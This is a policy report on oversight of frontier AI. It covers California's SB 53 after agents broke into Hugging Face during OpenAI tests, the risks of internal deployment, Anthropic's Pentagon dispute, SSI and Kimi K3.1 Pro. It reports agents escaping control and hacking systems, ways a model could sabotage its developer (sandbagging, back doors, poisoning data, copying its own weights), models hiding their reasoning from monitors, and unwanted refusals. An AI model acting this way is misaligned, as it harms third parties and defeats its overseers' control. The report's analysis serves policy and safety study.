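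A required report might not have added much in this case, because California allows 15 days from discovery and OpenAI told the public within two days of its July 19 alert. Arnold and Llerena note that the report has to contain little more than a date and a short summary. The gap in the law matters more when a company does not disclose an incident voluntarily. Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had broken into outside systems during testing. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those events either, so the public knows about them only because the companies chose to disclose them.

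The EU's rules may also not have covered the main model involved. The Next Web points out that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, which Internal Model 1 never was. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement might have brought part of the event within the act, but a report limited to that model would have left out most of the attack.

### SB 1047 and the calls to amend SB 53

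State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had first tried to pass a stronger law. His SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep a way to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law focused on only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

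Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach, citing its "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill." Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argues that mandatory audits and duties to prevent loss of control could have helped.

Rules that covered the breach might not have prevented it. A shutdown switch would have added little, because OpenAI could already stop the tests and chose not to on June 27. An audit could have done more if the auditor had examined how research staff reported strange behavior to the security team. But a yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that grew from a few messages to a break-in within two months. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 is weak in this case, since Internal Model 1 was about as large as OpenAI's leading public model.

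Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret urging Newsom to veto the bill. Khanna would prefer a federal institute that regulates reinforcement learning. Newsom's office replied to criticism of the veto by pointing to SB 53, which it said was designed to be updated as threats change.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. On August 21, 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company proposed extending the law to frontier models in training and evaluation and requiring developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It defined such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also called for stronger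 cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

This amendment would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" suggests that a developer would not have to wait for data to be stolen. But the definition protects only third parties. It might not cover an agent that seized control of OpenAI's own research servers, as some did on July 19, or a model that sabotaged its successor's training, even though the developer would have lost control of a frontier model in both cases. Dropping the injury requirement from SB 53's existing loss-of-control category would cover more of these cases.

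Calvin welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider was more skeptical, suggesting that OpenAI benefits from announcing that its unreleased models are frighteningly good at hacking and then taking credit for slowing them down.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the session, which left the legislature little time to act. The Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee had examined the breach at the August 10 hearing, where its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) puts the end of the process at September 30, Newsom's deadline for signing bills.

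The legislative session apparently left the reporting problem unsolved. On November 10, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ziosi and a dozen others (2026), still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of the things California needs to do. The state can revisit the question every year, because SB 53 requires its technology department to recommend annual updates to the law, although only the legislature can adopt them (California Governor's Office, 2025).

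### Investigations and California's lawsuit

States have used their general legal powers to seek information that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report. On August 4, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena later that month. In November, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, had also subpoenaed the company.

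California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state accuses the company of unfair and unlawful business practices for failing to stop its agents and for deceiving the public about this and similar incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It wants a court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A court could therefore set rules for OpenAI's internal testing without any government contract.

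The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. These claims have yet to be proved. If the figure is right, California learned of dozens of these incidents only because its attorney general investigated after one of them damaged another company.

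## Unreleased models at work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, but developers also use unreleased models for everyday work. At Anthropic and OpenAI, these models write code, produce training data and run experiments for the models that will replace them. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that in November 2026, an unreleased "research" version of Claude helped one of Anthropic's mathematicians prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

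Developers usually do their main safety testing shortly before a release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which suit products that mainly endanger the customer. A frontier model can also harm people who never use it. Product terms in government contracts mainly protect the buyer, so they are also poorly suited to preventing that harm.

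Two studies from 2025 set out most of the dangers of internal deployment. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* focuses on AI research that speeds up until people lose control of it, and on small groups gaining power that outsiders can't see. Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* emphasizes theft, misuse and sabotage, including by foreign governments. In 2026, Delaney and colleagues turned these concerns into questions a company can answer about whether a rogue model or employee would have the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm.

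### AI research that outpaces oversight

Suppose a developer gives its newest model the job of writing training code and running experiments. Its researchers can then try more ideas each month, and the best ones go into the next model. If that model is better at research, they give it more of the work. The number of people checking the work stays about the same, so each has more code and results to review. Eventually they may not understand the changes they approve or have time to test the model properly.

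Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of release, because a company's choices about its internal models determine which models outsiders get and when. A flaw introduced during internal deployment could end up in a product that an agency buys a year later. The agency could test the product but could not easily trace the flaw to its source.

Faster research could also make AI safer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety, although the company does not assume that safety will keep pace. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking whether automation advances capabilities more than safety, and whether people can still oversee the research as it speeds up. One of its proposed measures is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead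 of staff.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is worried about the same problem. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that OpenAI published its data on research acceleration (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

People still direct much of the work. At OpenAI, they set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the coding agents write. The company also found that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those that agents completed successfully over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

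Anthropic's threshold for this danger is AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold. Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models by more than the usual trend, but Anthropic attributed this to factors other than AI-accelerated research. The company was less confident that Mythos Preview was below the threshold than it had been for any previous model.

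### A model that works against its developer

The second danger doesn't require research to speed up at all. A model is misaligned if it acts against its developer's intentions, and an internal model may have access to the company's code and training systems. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines six ways in which Mythos Preview could do lasting damage from inside the company:

- doing deliberately weak work across many safety projects;
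- undermining particular safety projects;
- hiding back doors in code for a later misaligned model to use;
- poisoning the training data of future models;
- copying its own weights out of the company and operating independently;
- keeping an unauthorized copy of itself running inside the company.

Such damage could spread through poisoned training data. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview to generate data. A misaligned model could add examples that taught its successor to behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. If reviewers missed them, the successor would start with the flaw and might later generate data for the model after it. By the time the company sold a model with the flaw, the model that caused it could be long out of use.

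Anthropic could not rule out any of the six on the grounds that Mythos Preview lacked access. The model couldn't manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to do most of them. Anthropic's assessment therefore depended on whether the model would try and whether monitoring and security would stop it.

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date and did not believe it had dangerous goals of its own. But the model sometimes took actions it shouldn't have to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases earlier versions had actively concealed what they were doing. During training, the model had also tried to get more access when blocked. Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but wrote that the same standard of rigor would not be enough for more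 capable models.

Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models." The rating refers to probability, not severity. The company prioritized versions of this threat that could greatly raise the likelihood of a later catastrophe, for example by half or more.

That assessment dates from April, and the evidence since then is less reassuring. Monitoring depends heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people watching. If so, a developer could have complete logs of what its model wrote and still not know why the model acted.

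Monitoring can also miss things. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had used to watch its internal agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its October post *How we detect frontier model misalignment*.

### Theft and misuse by insiders

Acharya and Delaney argue that internal models are also a prime target for theft by foreign governments, because these models may be well ahead of anything public in AI research, hacking and biotechnology. They think the industry's security is probably insufficient against such attackers.

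Delaney and colleagues point out that a thief could use a stolen model to automate AI research. A single theft could then help a rival developer for years, because the models the developer later built would no longer depend on the stolen one.

The same study warns that companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit too. The gap between internal and public models would then widen, and each internal model would be worth more to a thief. A contract for a public model could require good security for that model's weights, but the thief would be trying to steal the internal model's weights.

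Employees can misuse an internal model without stealing it. A company may let staff change the model's instructions or connect it to other systems, which a customer usually can't do. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee could redirect a model toward harmful goals this way, on purpose or through badly written instructions. Researchers also normally use versions without safety filters. Anthropic used one to test how much Mythos Preview could help people write virology protocols, since the ordinary version might have refused.

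In the largest version of this danger, a few people could hold abilities that nobody else has. If one company had a model far better than any other at hacking, its leaders or a small group of its staff could break into systems whose owners had no comparable model to defend them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* raises this as a threat to society because the public might not learn about such power until somebody used it. This concern rests more on reasoning than on incidents, and it would remain even if the model were perfectly obedient.

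### How much of the research AI already does

These dangers grow as companies give their models more work. Public tests show how quickly the models have improved at research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores were close to the maximum.

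Figures from inside the companies show how much of this ability they use. In September, Campbell (2026) reported the best-known one in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic gave two figures for code in its October securities filing, and Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, analyzed an earlier one. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI.

| Measure | Figure | Basis |
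|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | Amount of code |
| Code contributed per engineer per day at Anthropic, third quarter | More than 45 times the 2024 level | Amount of code |
| Anthropic's code written by Claude, September | More than 90% | Share of code contributions |
| Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude, August | 26% | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
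| Work by agents in OpenAI's research organization, mid-August | 3.1 workdays for each human workday | Total running time, in 8-hour days |

The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes is no longer a good measure of change because it can hardly rise further, even though the amount of code has kept growing. In January, Kwon and Casper cited a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI already generated about 90% of the company's code. The share of research that Claude leads is more informative because it has risen from under 1% in February, according to Anthropic's September post on the pace of AI development. Claude did this research under human supervision, and the figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's models, which are less reliable than a count.

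More code does not speed up research proportionally. As a rough illustration, in a standard economic model where code accounts for a third of research output and everything else stays fixed, output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code would double output.

Kwa tried several models of this type, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled each Anthropic researcher's output. He assumed that a line of code was as useful and as concise as it had been before 2025, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. A month later, Anthropic gave a lower estimate in its own risk report, saying that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

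The two estimates could both be roughly right. Kwa measured researchers' output, but the pace of research also depends on computing power, which doesn't grow when researchers code faster. Anthropic's lower figure seems the better guide to how fast its models were improving in August. Kwa's may be the better guide to how much oversight is needed, because people have to review the output whether or not it speeds up research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests a more direct measure of oversight, the share of model-written changes that a human reviews.

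OpenAI reports that its agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff until June 2026, and that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. The top tenth were using more than $7,000 a day. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern," which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

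#### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

OpenAI does not disclose how it divides its computing power between research and serving customers, but it does report how new safety rules affected its research computing. On August 7, the company confined Astra to more secure research systems because of preliminary evidence of the model's hacking ability. In the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analyzed. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

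Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers had mostly moved their experiments to other models. This was sensible if the danger was specific to Astra. But if a contract condition named a particular model or set a high threshold for hacking ability, a developer could likewise comply by moving the computing power to a model the condition didn't cover.

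### The days before a contract could apply

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra show how long a frontier model can exist before any government contract could cover it.

Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first such review, before letting staff use the model widely. Internal use of an early version began on February 24, 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced it was offering the model to organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. It decided against general release, so an agency still could not buy the model as an ordinary product. Some government organizations had access, but only to test it.

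OpenAI has not said when it began using Astra internally. Its account of its research computing includes experiments with Astra-class models from July 20, and a model from the same family was active in its systems on July 19. Customers first got access on September 3. An agency might have bought Astra soon afterward under OpenAI's existing offer. The new agreement with GSA began on October 1.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
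|---|---|---|
| In use or training inside the company | February 24, 2026 | July 20, 2026, at the latest |
| First access for outside customers | April 7, 2026 | September 3, 2026 |
| Days between the two | 42 | 45 |
| First purchase open to agencies | No general sale | September 3 at the earliest; October 1 under the new agreement |
| **Days when no contract for the model could apply** | At least 42 | At least 45; 73 under the new agreement |

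Both totals are minimums, because the count for Mythos Preview leaves out its training before February 24 and Astra's training could have begun well before July 20. The two starting dates also mark different things, so the totals don't show that one company waited longer than the other.

Delaney and colleagues note that the period before release had been getting shorter since GPT-4, but a shorter wait does not necessarily mean less exposure, because a company can now do much more in six weeks. At the mid-August rate, OpenAI's agents would have done about 102 workdays of work for each full-time researcher in the 33 weekdays between July 20 and Astra's release, though not all of those agents ran on Astra.

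A company-wide condition could have applied to OpenAI throughout. The threat of losing federal business would have put little pressure on Anthropic, however, after Trump ordered agencies in February to stop using its technology.

Even a model that reaches the market may exist in more than one form. By June 2026, Anthropic was offering a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of the model's powerful capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). A contract for one would not automatically cover the other. A research model, such as the version of Claude behind the Riemann proof, may never come under a contract at all.

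### The debate over keeping models internal

On November 24, 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be safely released. The report draws on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

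People at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some see this as a solution in which outsiders could still benefit through products for business, science or mathematics without getting the full model. Others think the companies should stop training new models, and some believe the control problem can be fixed. Several employees told Axios that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are.

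The case for keeping a model internal is strongest when the danger comes from its users, because a company knows who its employees are, can record what they do, and can withdraw the model from all of them at once. Mythos Preview, for example, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and Anthropic held it back because broad access could have helped attackers. But if Anthropic had kept it entirely internal, the organizations that maintain important software could not have used it to find their own flaws.

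Anthropic's risk assessment takes the same view of access and leaves out dangers that depend on outside use, because the company had not released Mythos Preview generally. Its "very low" rating therefore applies mainly to the model's work inside the company. Anthropic did not estimate what share of the total risk came from internal use or would have been added by a general release.

The shares of risk that come from release and from internal use differ by harm, so a single overall split would mean little. Release probably accounts for most of the risk that someone will use a model to build a weapon or attack a company, because it gives so many more people access. Nearly all the risk of sabotage of the next model comes from internal use, since customers don't give a model access to the developer's training systems. Theft falls somewhere between these two cases. Keeping models internal would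 considerably reduce the risk of misuse, but it could increase the risk of sabotage if companies used the models more heavily to make up for lost sales.

Anthropic's spokesperson likewise told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models. It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Those requirements address the worry about release, but slower releases also mean longer internal use.

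Keeping models internal would also reduce the pressure on a company to fix faults that outsiders find, since outsiders would see the models only by invitation. Other industries don't rely on a product launch for oversight. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and that drug companies must submit trial plans before they test a drug on people. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to move AI in that direction, and its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts internal use as deployment.

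If developers kept their strongest models for internal use, purchase conditions would be much less effective. Agencies would buy narrower or weaker products, so their contracts would cover a shrinking part of what the companies could do. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell why a developer had held a model back. The company might fear what the public would do with it or want to keep a research advantage over its rivals, and in either case it would not have to explain the decision to a contracting officer.

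## Developers with no product or no government contract

Anthropic and OpenAI were selling to federal agencies when they began using the models described above. Purchase conditions give the government much less leverage when a developer sells nothing, like Safe Superintelligence, or when the government stops buying from it, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They set out to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without releasing lesser products first. In July 2026 the company had no revenue and no plans to sell AI products in the near future, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Only 33 people on LinkedIn listed SSI as their employer, a rough guide to its size.

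SSI still raised $1 billion from investors in September 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025, when they valued it at $32 billion. PitchBook, a market data company, puts the total raised before the latest deal at $7 billion, so the known rounds account for less than half of it.

In that deal, on July 27, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia took a large stake in SSI, which Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, calls "a lab with no product". The companies have not disclosed the terms, but several news organizations put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion. SSI says it can now increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. It had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*.

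Nvidia got a close look at SSI's secret research before investing. It had money and chips that SSI wanted, while a government that buys nothing from SSI has no comparable bargaining power. SSI was also not among the five companies that had announced agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, by May 2026.

SSI may have come close to a release in August. Gavin Baker, an investor, had said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at one of SSI's backers, then said he had access to what he called the most important new model of the year, but he didn't name its developer. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) connects the two remarks but cites no confirmation from SSI, which had published no research in its first two years. No public report appears to have confirmed a release since.

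A purchase condition could not have affected SSI at that time, because SSI had no sales for a product term to govern and no federal business to lose under a company-wide condition. Releasing a product would not change this unless SSI also wanted to sell to the government.

### The dispute over Claude's permitted uses

Anthropic, by contrast, was already a federal supplier. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This history comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and neither side disputes most of it.

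The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

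These restrictions were terms that a supplier imposed on its customer. They were weak because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But Hegseth said the department had "many other vendors to choose from" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

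Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon formalized the designation in early March under two separate laws.

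The Pentagon then ended its own agreements with Anthropic, started taking Claude off its systems and told other contractors not to use the company as a subcontractor, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

### The court rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, because the two laws behind the designation send challenges to different courts. The courts reached opposite results.

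| Measure | Effect | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Keeps Anthropic out of covered Pentagon purchases, including as a subcontractor | In force; appeals court upheld it on September 25 |
| Designation under a separate defense procurement law | Restricts Anthropic's role in sensitive Pentagon systems | Struck down on August 27 |
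| Trump's order to agencies | Ends all federal use of Anthropic's technology | Blocked |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Ends all their business with Anthropic | Blocked |

In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin (2026) temporarily blocked the last three measures on March 26. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to switch to other AI providers by lawful means. She made the block permanent in August, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied the company a fair process.

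The government gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had relied on the claim that Anthropic kept hidden access to Claude after delivery, but it backed away from this during the case. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

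The federal appeals court in Washington viewed the Pentagon's case much more favorably, ruling 2 to 1 on September 25 that the designation under the supply chain act was lawful and was not retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, as saying that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

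The majority's concern fits poorly with the California case, where Anthropic had no way to switch off a deployed model. But a model can refuse a request because of its training or filters, without any action by its developer. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. Refusals are therefore a real risk, though Anthropic's handling of that case hardly suggests sabotage.

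Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to reconsider. The case was still open in November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its covered purchases. Civilian agencies may buy Claude but do not have to.

### What Anthropic and the agencies did next

The ban did not stop Anthropic from developing or releasing models. It announced Mythos Preview less than six weeks after Trump's order, was offering newer models by June, and was using a more advanced, unreleased one by November. The government did restrict Anthropic's models in June, but it used export controls, which don't depend on a contract.

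Parts of the government also found it hard to stop using Claude. The military was reportedly still using it for operations in Iran when the Pentagon announced the designation. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic withdrew it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. In late August, CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* still described Claude as a model the military uses.

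Some officials wanted more of Anthropic's technology. Immediately after the February actions, the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract and told the company "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas. The government never fully carried out a complete and lasting exclusion, so the ban is a poor test of what one would do.

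### What exclusion ends

Refusing to buy from a developer is the most severe sanction a government has as a purchaser, but it ends the contract that would contain any safety terms. Suppose a developer agreed to report every escape by a model within 72 hours and then failed to report one. The government could end the contract and refuse to sign another. The developer would keep the model's weights, its computers and its other customers, and it would have no contractual duty to report the next escape.

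The government could still sue over false claims the company made as a contractor, but the False Claims Act would do little to discourage later misconduct. Agencies would also lose any contractual right to inspect the company's records, probably when officials most wanted to see them.

When the Pentagon barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on covered work, it also lost the ability to impose terms on Anthropic indirectly, through flow-down clauses in the contracts for that work.

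The direct loss of sales may also be fairly small for a leading developer. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts. Much of that loss would probably come from other customers, including military contractors that Hegseth had told to cut ties with Anthropic. His order threatened the company's commercial business in a way that refusing to buy Claude would not have.

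Judge Lin ruled that the statute gave Hegseth no authority to impose that boycott. Congress could presumably write a narrower version into law, and it might be the only purchase condition that could affect SSI. Ordinary flow-down requirements would not reach SSI because SSI supplies nothing to federal contractors. But SSI buys from companies that do business with the government, such as Google. Congress could bar federal contractors from providing computing power to any developer that didn't meet certain safety standards, which would put pressure on SSI even if it never signed a federal contract.

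Such a rule would in effect regulate AI developers, and Google and other suppliers of computing power would have to enforce it.

The appeals court's decision might also help a future defense secretary who cared more about safety. If a supplier's restrictions can make its model too unreliable for military use, a history of models escaping from tests presumably could too. But a designation on those grounds would only keep the supplier's products out of Pentagon purchases, and the supplier could continue the same tests.

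### The effect on other suppliers

Excluding a company may influence other companies more than the company itself. Tillipman notes that every other frontier developer saw the consequences Anthropic faced for defying the government, and that they all want more federal business. On this view, the government rarely needs to use the sanction, because suppliers will accept its terms to avoid the same treatment.

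OpenAI's behavior gives this argument some support. It announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The terms allowed "any lawful use", with limits tied to existing law and Pentagon policy. Within days of Trump signing the June order on voluntary testing, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to covered models. Anthropic praised the order too, despite its dispute with the administration.

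Anthropic has made a version of this argument in court. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company warned that the September ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic has reason to emphasize the ruling's consequences because it wants the ruling overturned, but others share its concern. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company, as did several technology trade groups.

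The threat of exclusion therefore probably influences suppliers, especially when the government's demand is easy to meet. OpenAI gave the Pentagon more control over how it used the models, but says it kept control of access and its technical safeguards. OpenAI did not have to delay a training run or change its research.

Other motives also make the effect hard to measure. OpenAI wanted the Pentagon's business before Hegseth acted against Anthropic, and Tillipman points out that companies had reason to welcome the June order because they expected to help write its details. Suppliers could instead conclude from the government's continued use of Claude that they have less to fear from exclusion if they make themselves hard to replace.

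The pressure in this case was for fewer restrictions on the government, so it is uncertain how well similar pressure would work for safety. Hegseth could tell Anthropic that other vendors would accept "all lawful uses", because a vendor loses little by dropping a restriction on a customer. It would be harder to find another vendor willing to isolate all its research models or pause a large training run.

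### Revenue, spending and unknown compute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did not affect its duties under California's SB 53, which depend on its revenue and training. SSI could be exempt from most of those duties, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The review proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would also cover a company that spent $100 million a year on computing for frontier training.

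| Test | Safe Superintelligence | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^26 operations (SB 53) | Unknown | Almost certainly |
| Revenue above $500 million (SB 53's fullest duties) | No | Yes |
| $100 million a year on frontier training (ARI) | Probably | Almost certainly |

SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, but Nvidia's investment in SSI probably does not make Nvidia's revenue count toward the threshold. The law defines affiliates by control, and at SSI's 2025 valuation, $5 billion would buy less than a sixth of the company. A higher valuation in 2026 would make the share smaller.

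If SSI has begun training a model that will pass 10^26 operations, it is still a frontier developer under California law, and the lighter duties apply. For example, it would have to report critical safety incidents once the model had passed the threshold. It would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of risks from internal use. The lack of summaries matters especially for SSI, because a company that plans to keep its work private until it reaches superintelligence would do nearly all its development as internal use. New York and Illinois set the same revenue threshold for registration, so SSI would not have to register there either.

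SSI would probably meet ARI's spending test, since the $100 million threshold is about 1.4% of the $7 billion SSI had raised before Nvidia invested. But SSI has not published its spending, and the test counts only frontier training, so a company could spend heavily on small experiments without meeting it.

SSI also hasn't said how much computing power it had before the Nvidia deal, so the total after its promised tenfold increase is unknown. It could clearly afford to train a model using more than the threshold of 10^26 operations, though that doesn't show that it has done so. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, that many operations would cost roughly $140 million, and newer chips should lower the cost.

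Public information about Anthropic also has gaps. The company is not known to have published how many operations it used to train Mythos Preview, or how it divides its computing power between training, internal work and customers. A securities filing may show its total spending on computing, but not how much went into a particular model. These gaps matter less for deciding whether the law covers Anthropic, because its revenue is far above the threshold and nobody doubts that it trains frontier models.

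A compute threshold could also miss SSI because of the kind of research it does. Sutskever has argued that just adding data and computing power brings smaller gains than it used to, and that today's models generalize much worse than people do. SSI is looking for a method that learns better. It still wants a very large computer to scale up its work, so it may well pass 10^26 operations. But if the method produced a dangerous model with less computing than that, SB 53 would not apply to SSI, no matter how much money the company had raised.

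## Chinese open-weight models and the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company with no known US government business, is even harder to influence through purchasing than Safe Superintelligence. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published the model's weights on November 4. Anyone with enough computing power can now run the model without Moonshot's involvement.

### How capable the model is

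*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro leads all open-weight models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. On December 3 it scored 337, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on public sale, scored 368. A closed model first matched K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on December 1 and was about six months behind the closed models. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gaps could be longer.

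Other comparisons are more mixed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that at launch only Claude Opus 5.5 beat K3.1 Pro on another Artificial Analysis score, and that Moonshot charged half as much as Anthropic did for Opus. But according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), K3.1 Pro ranked 13th overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' sessions.

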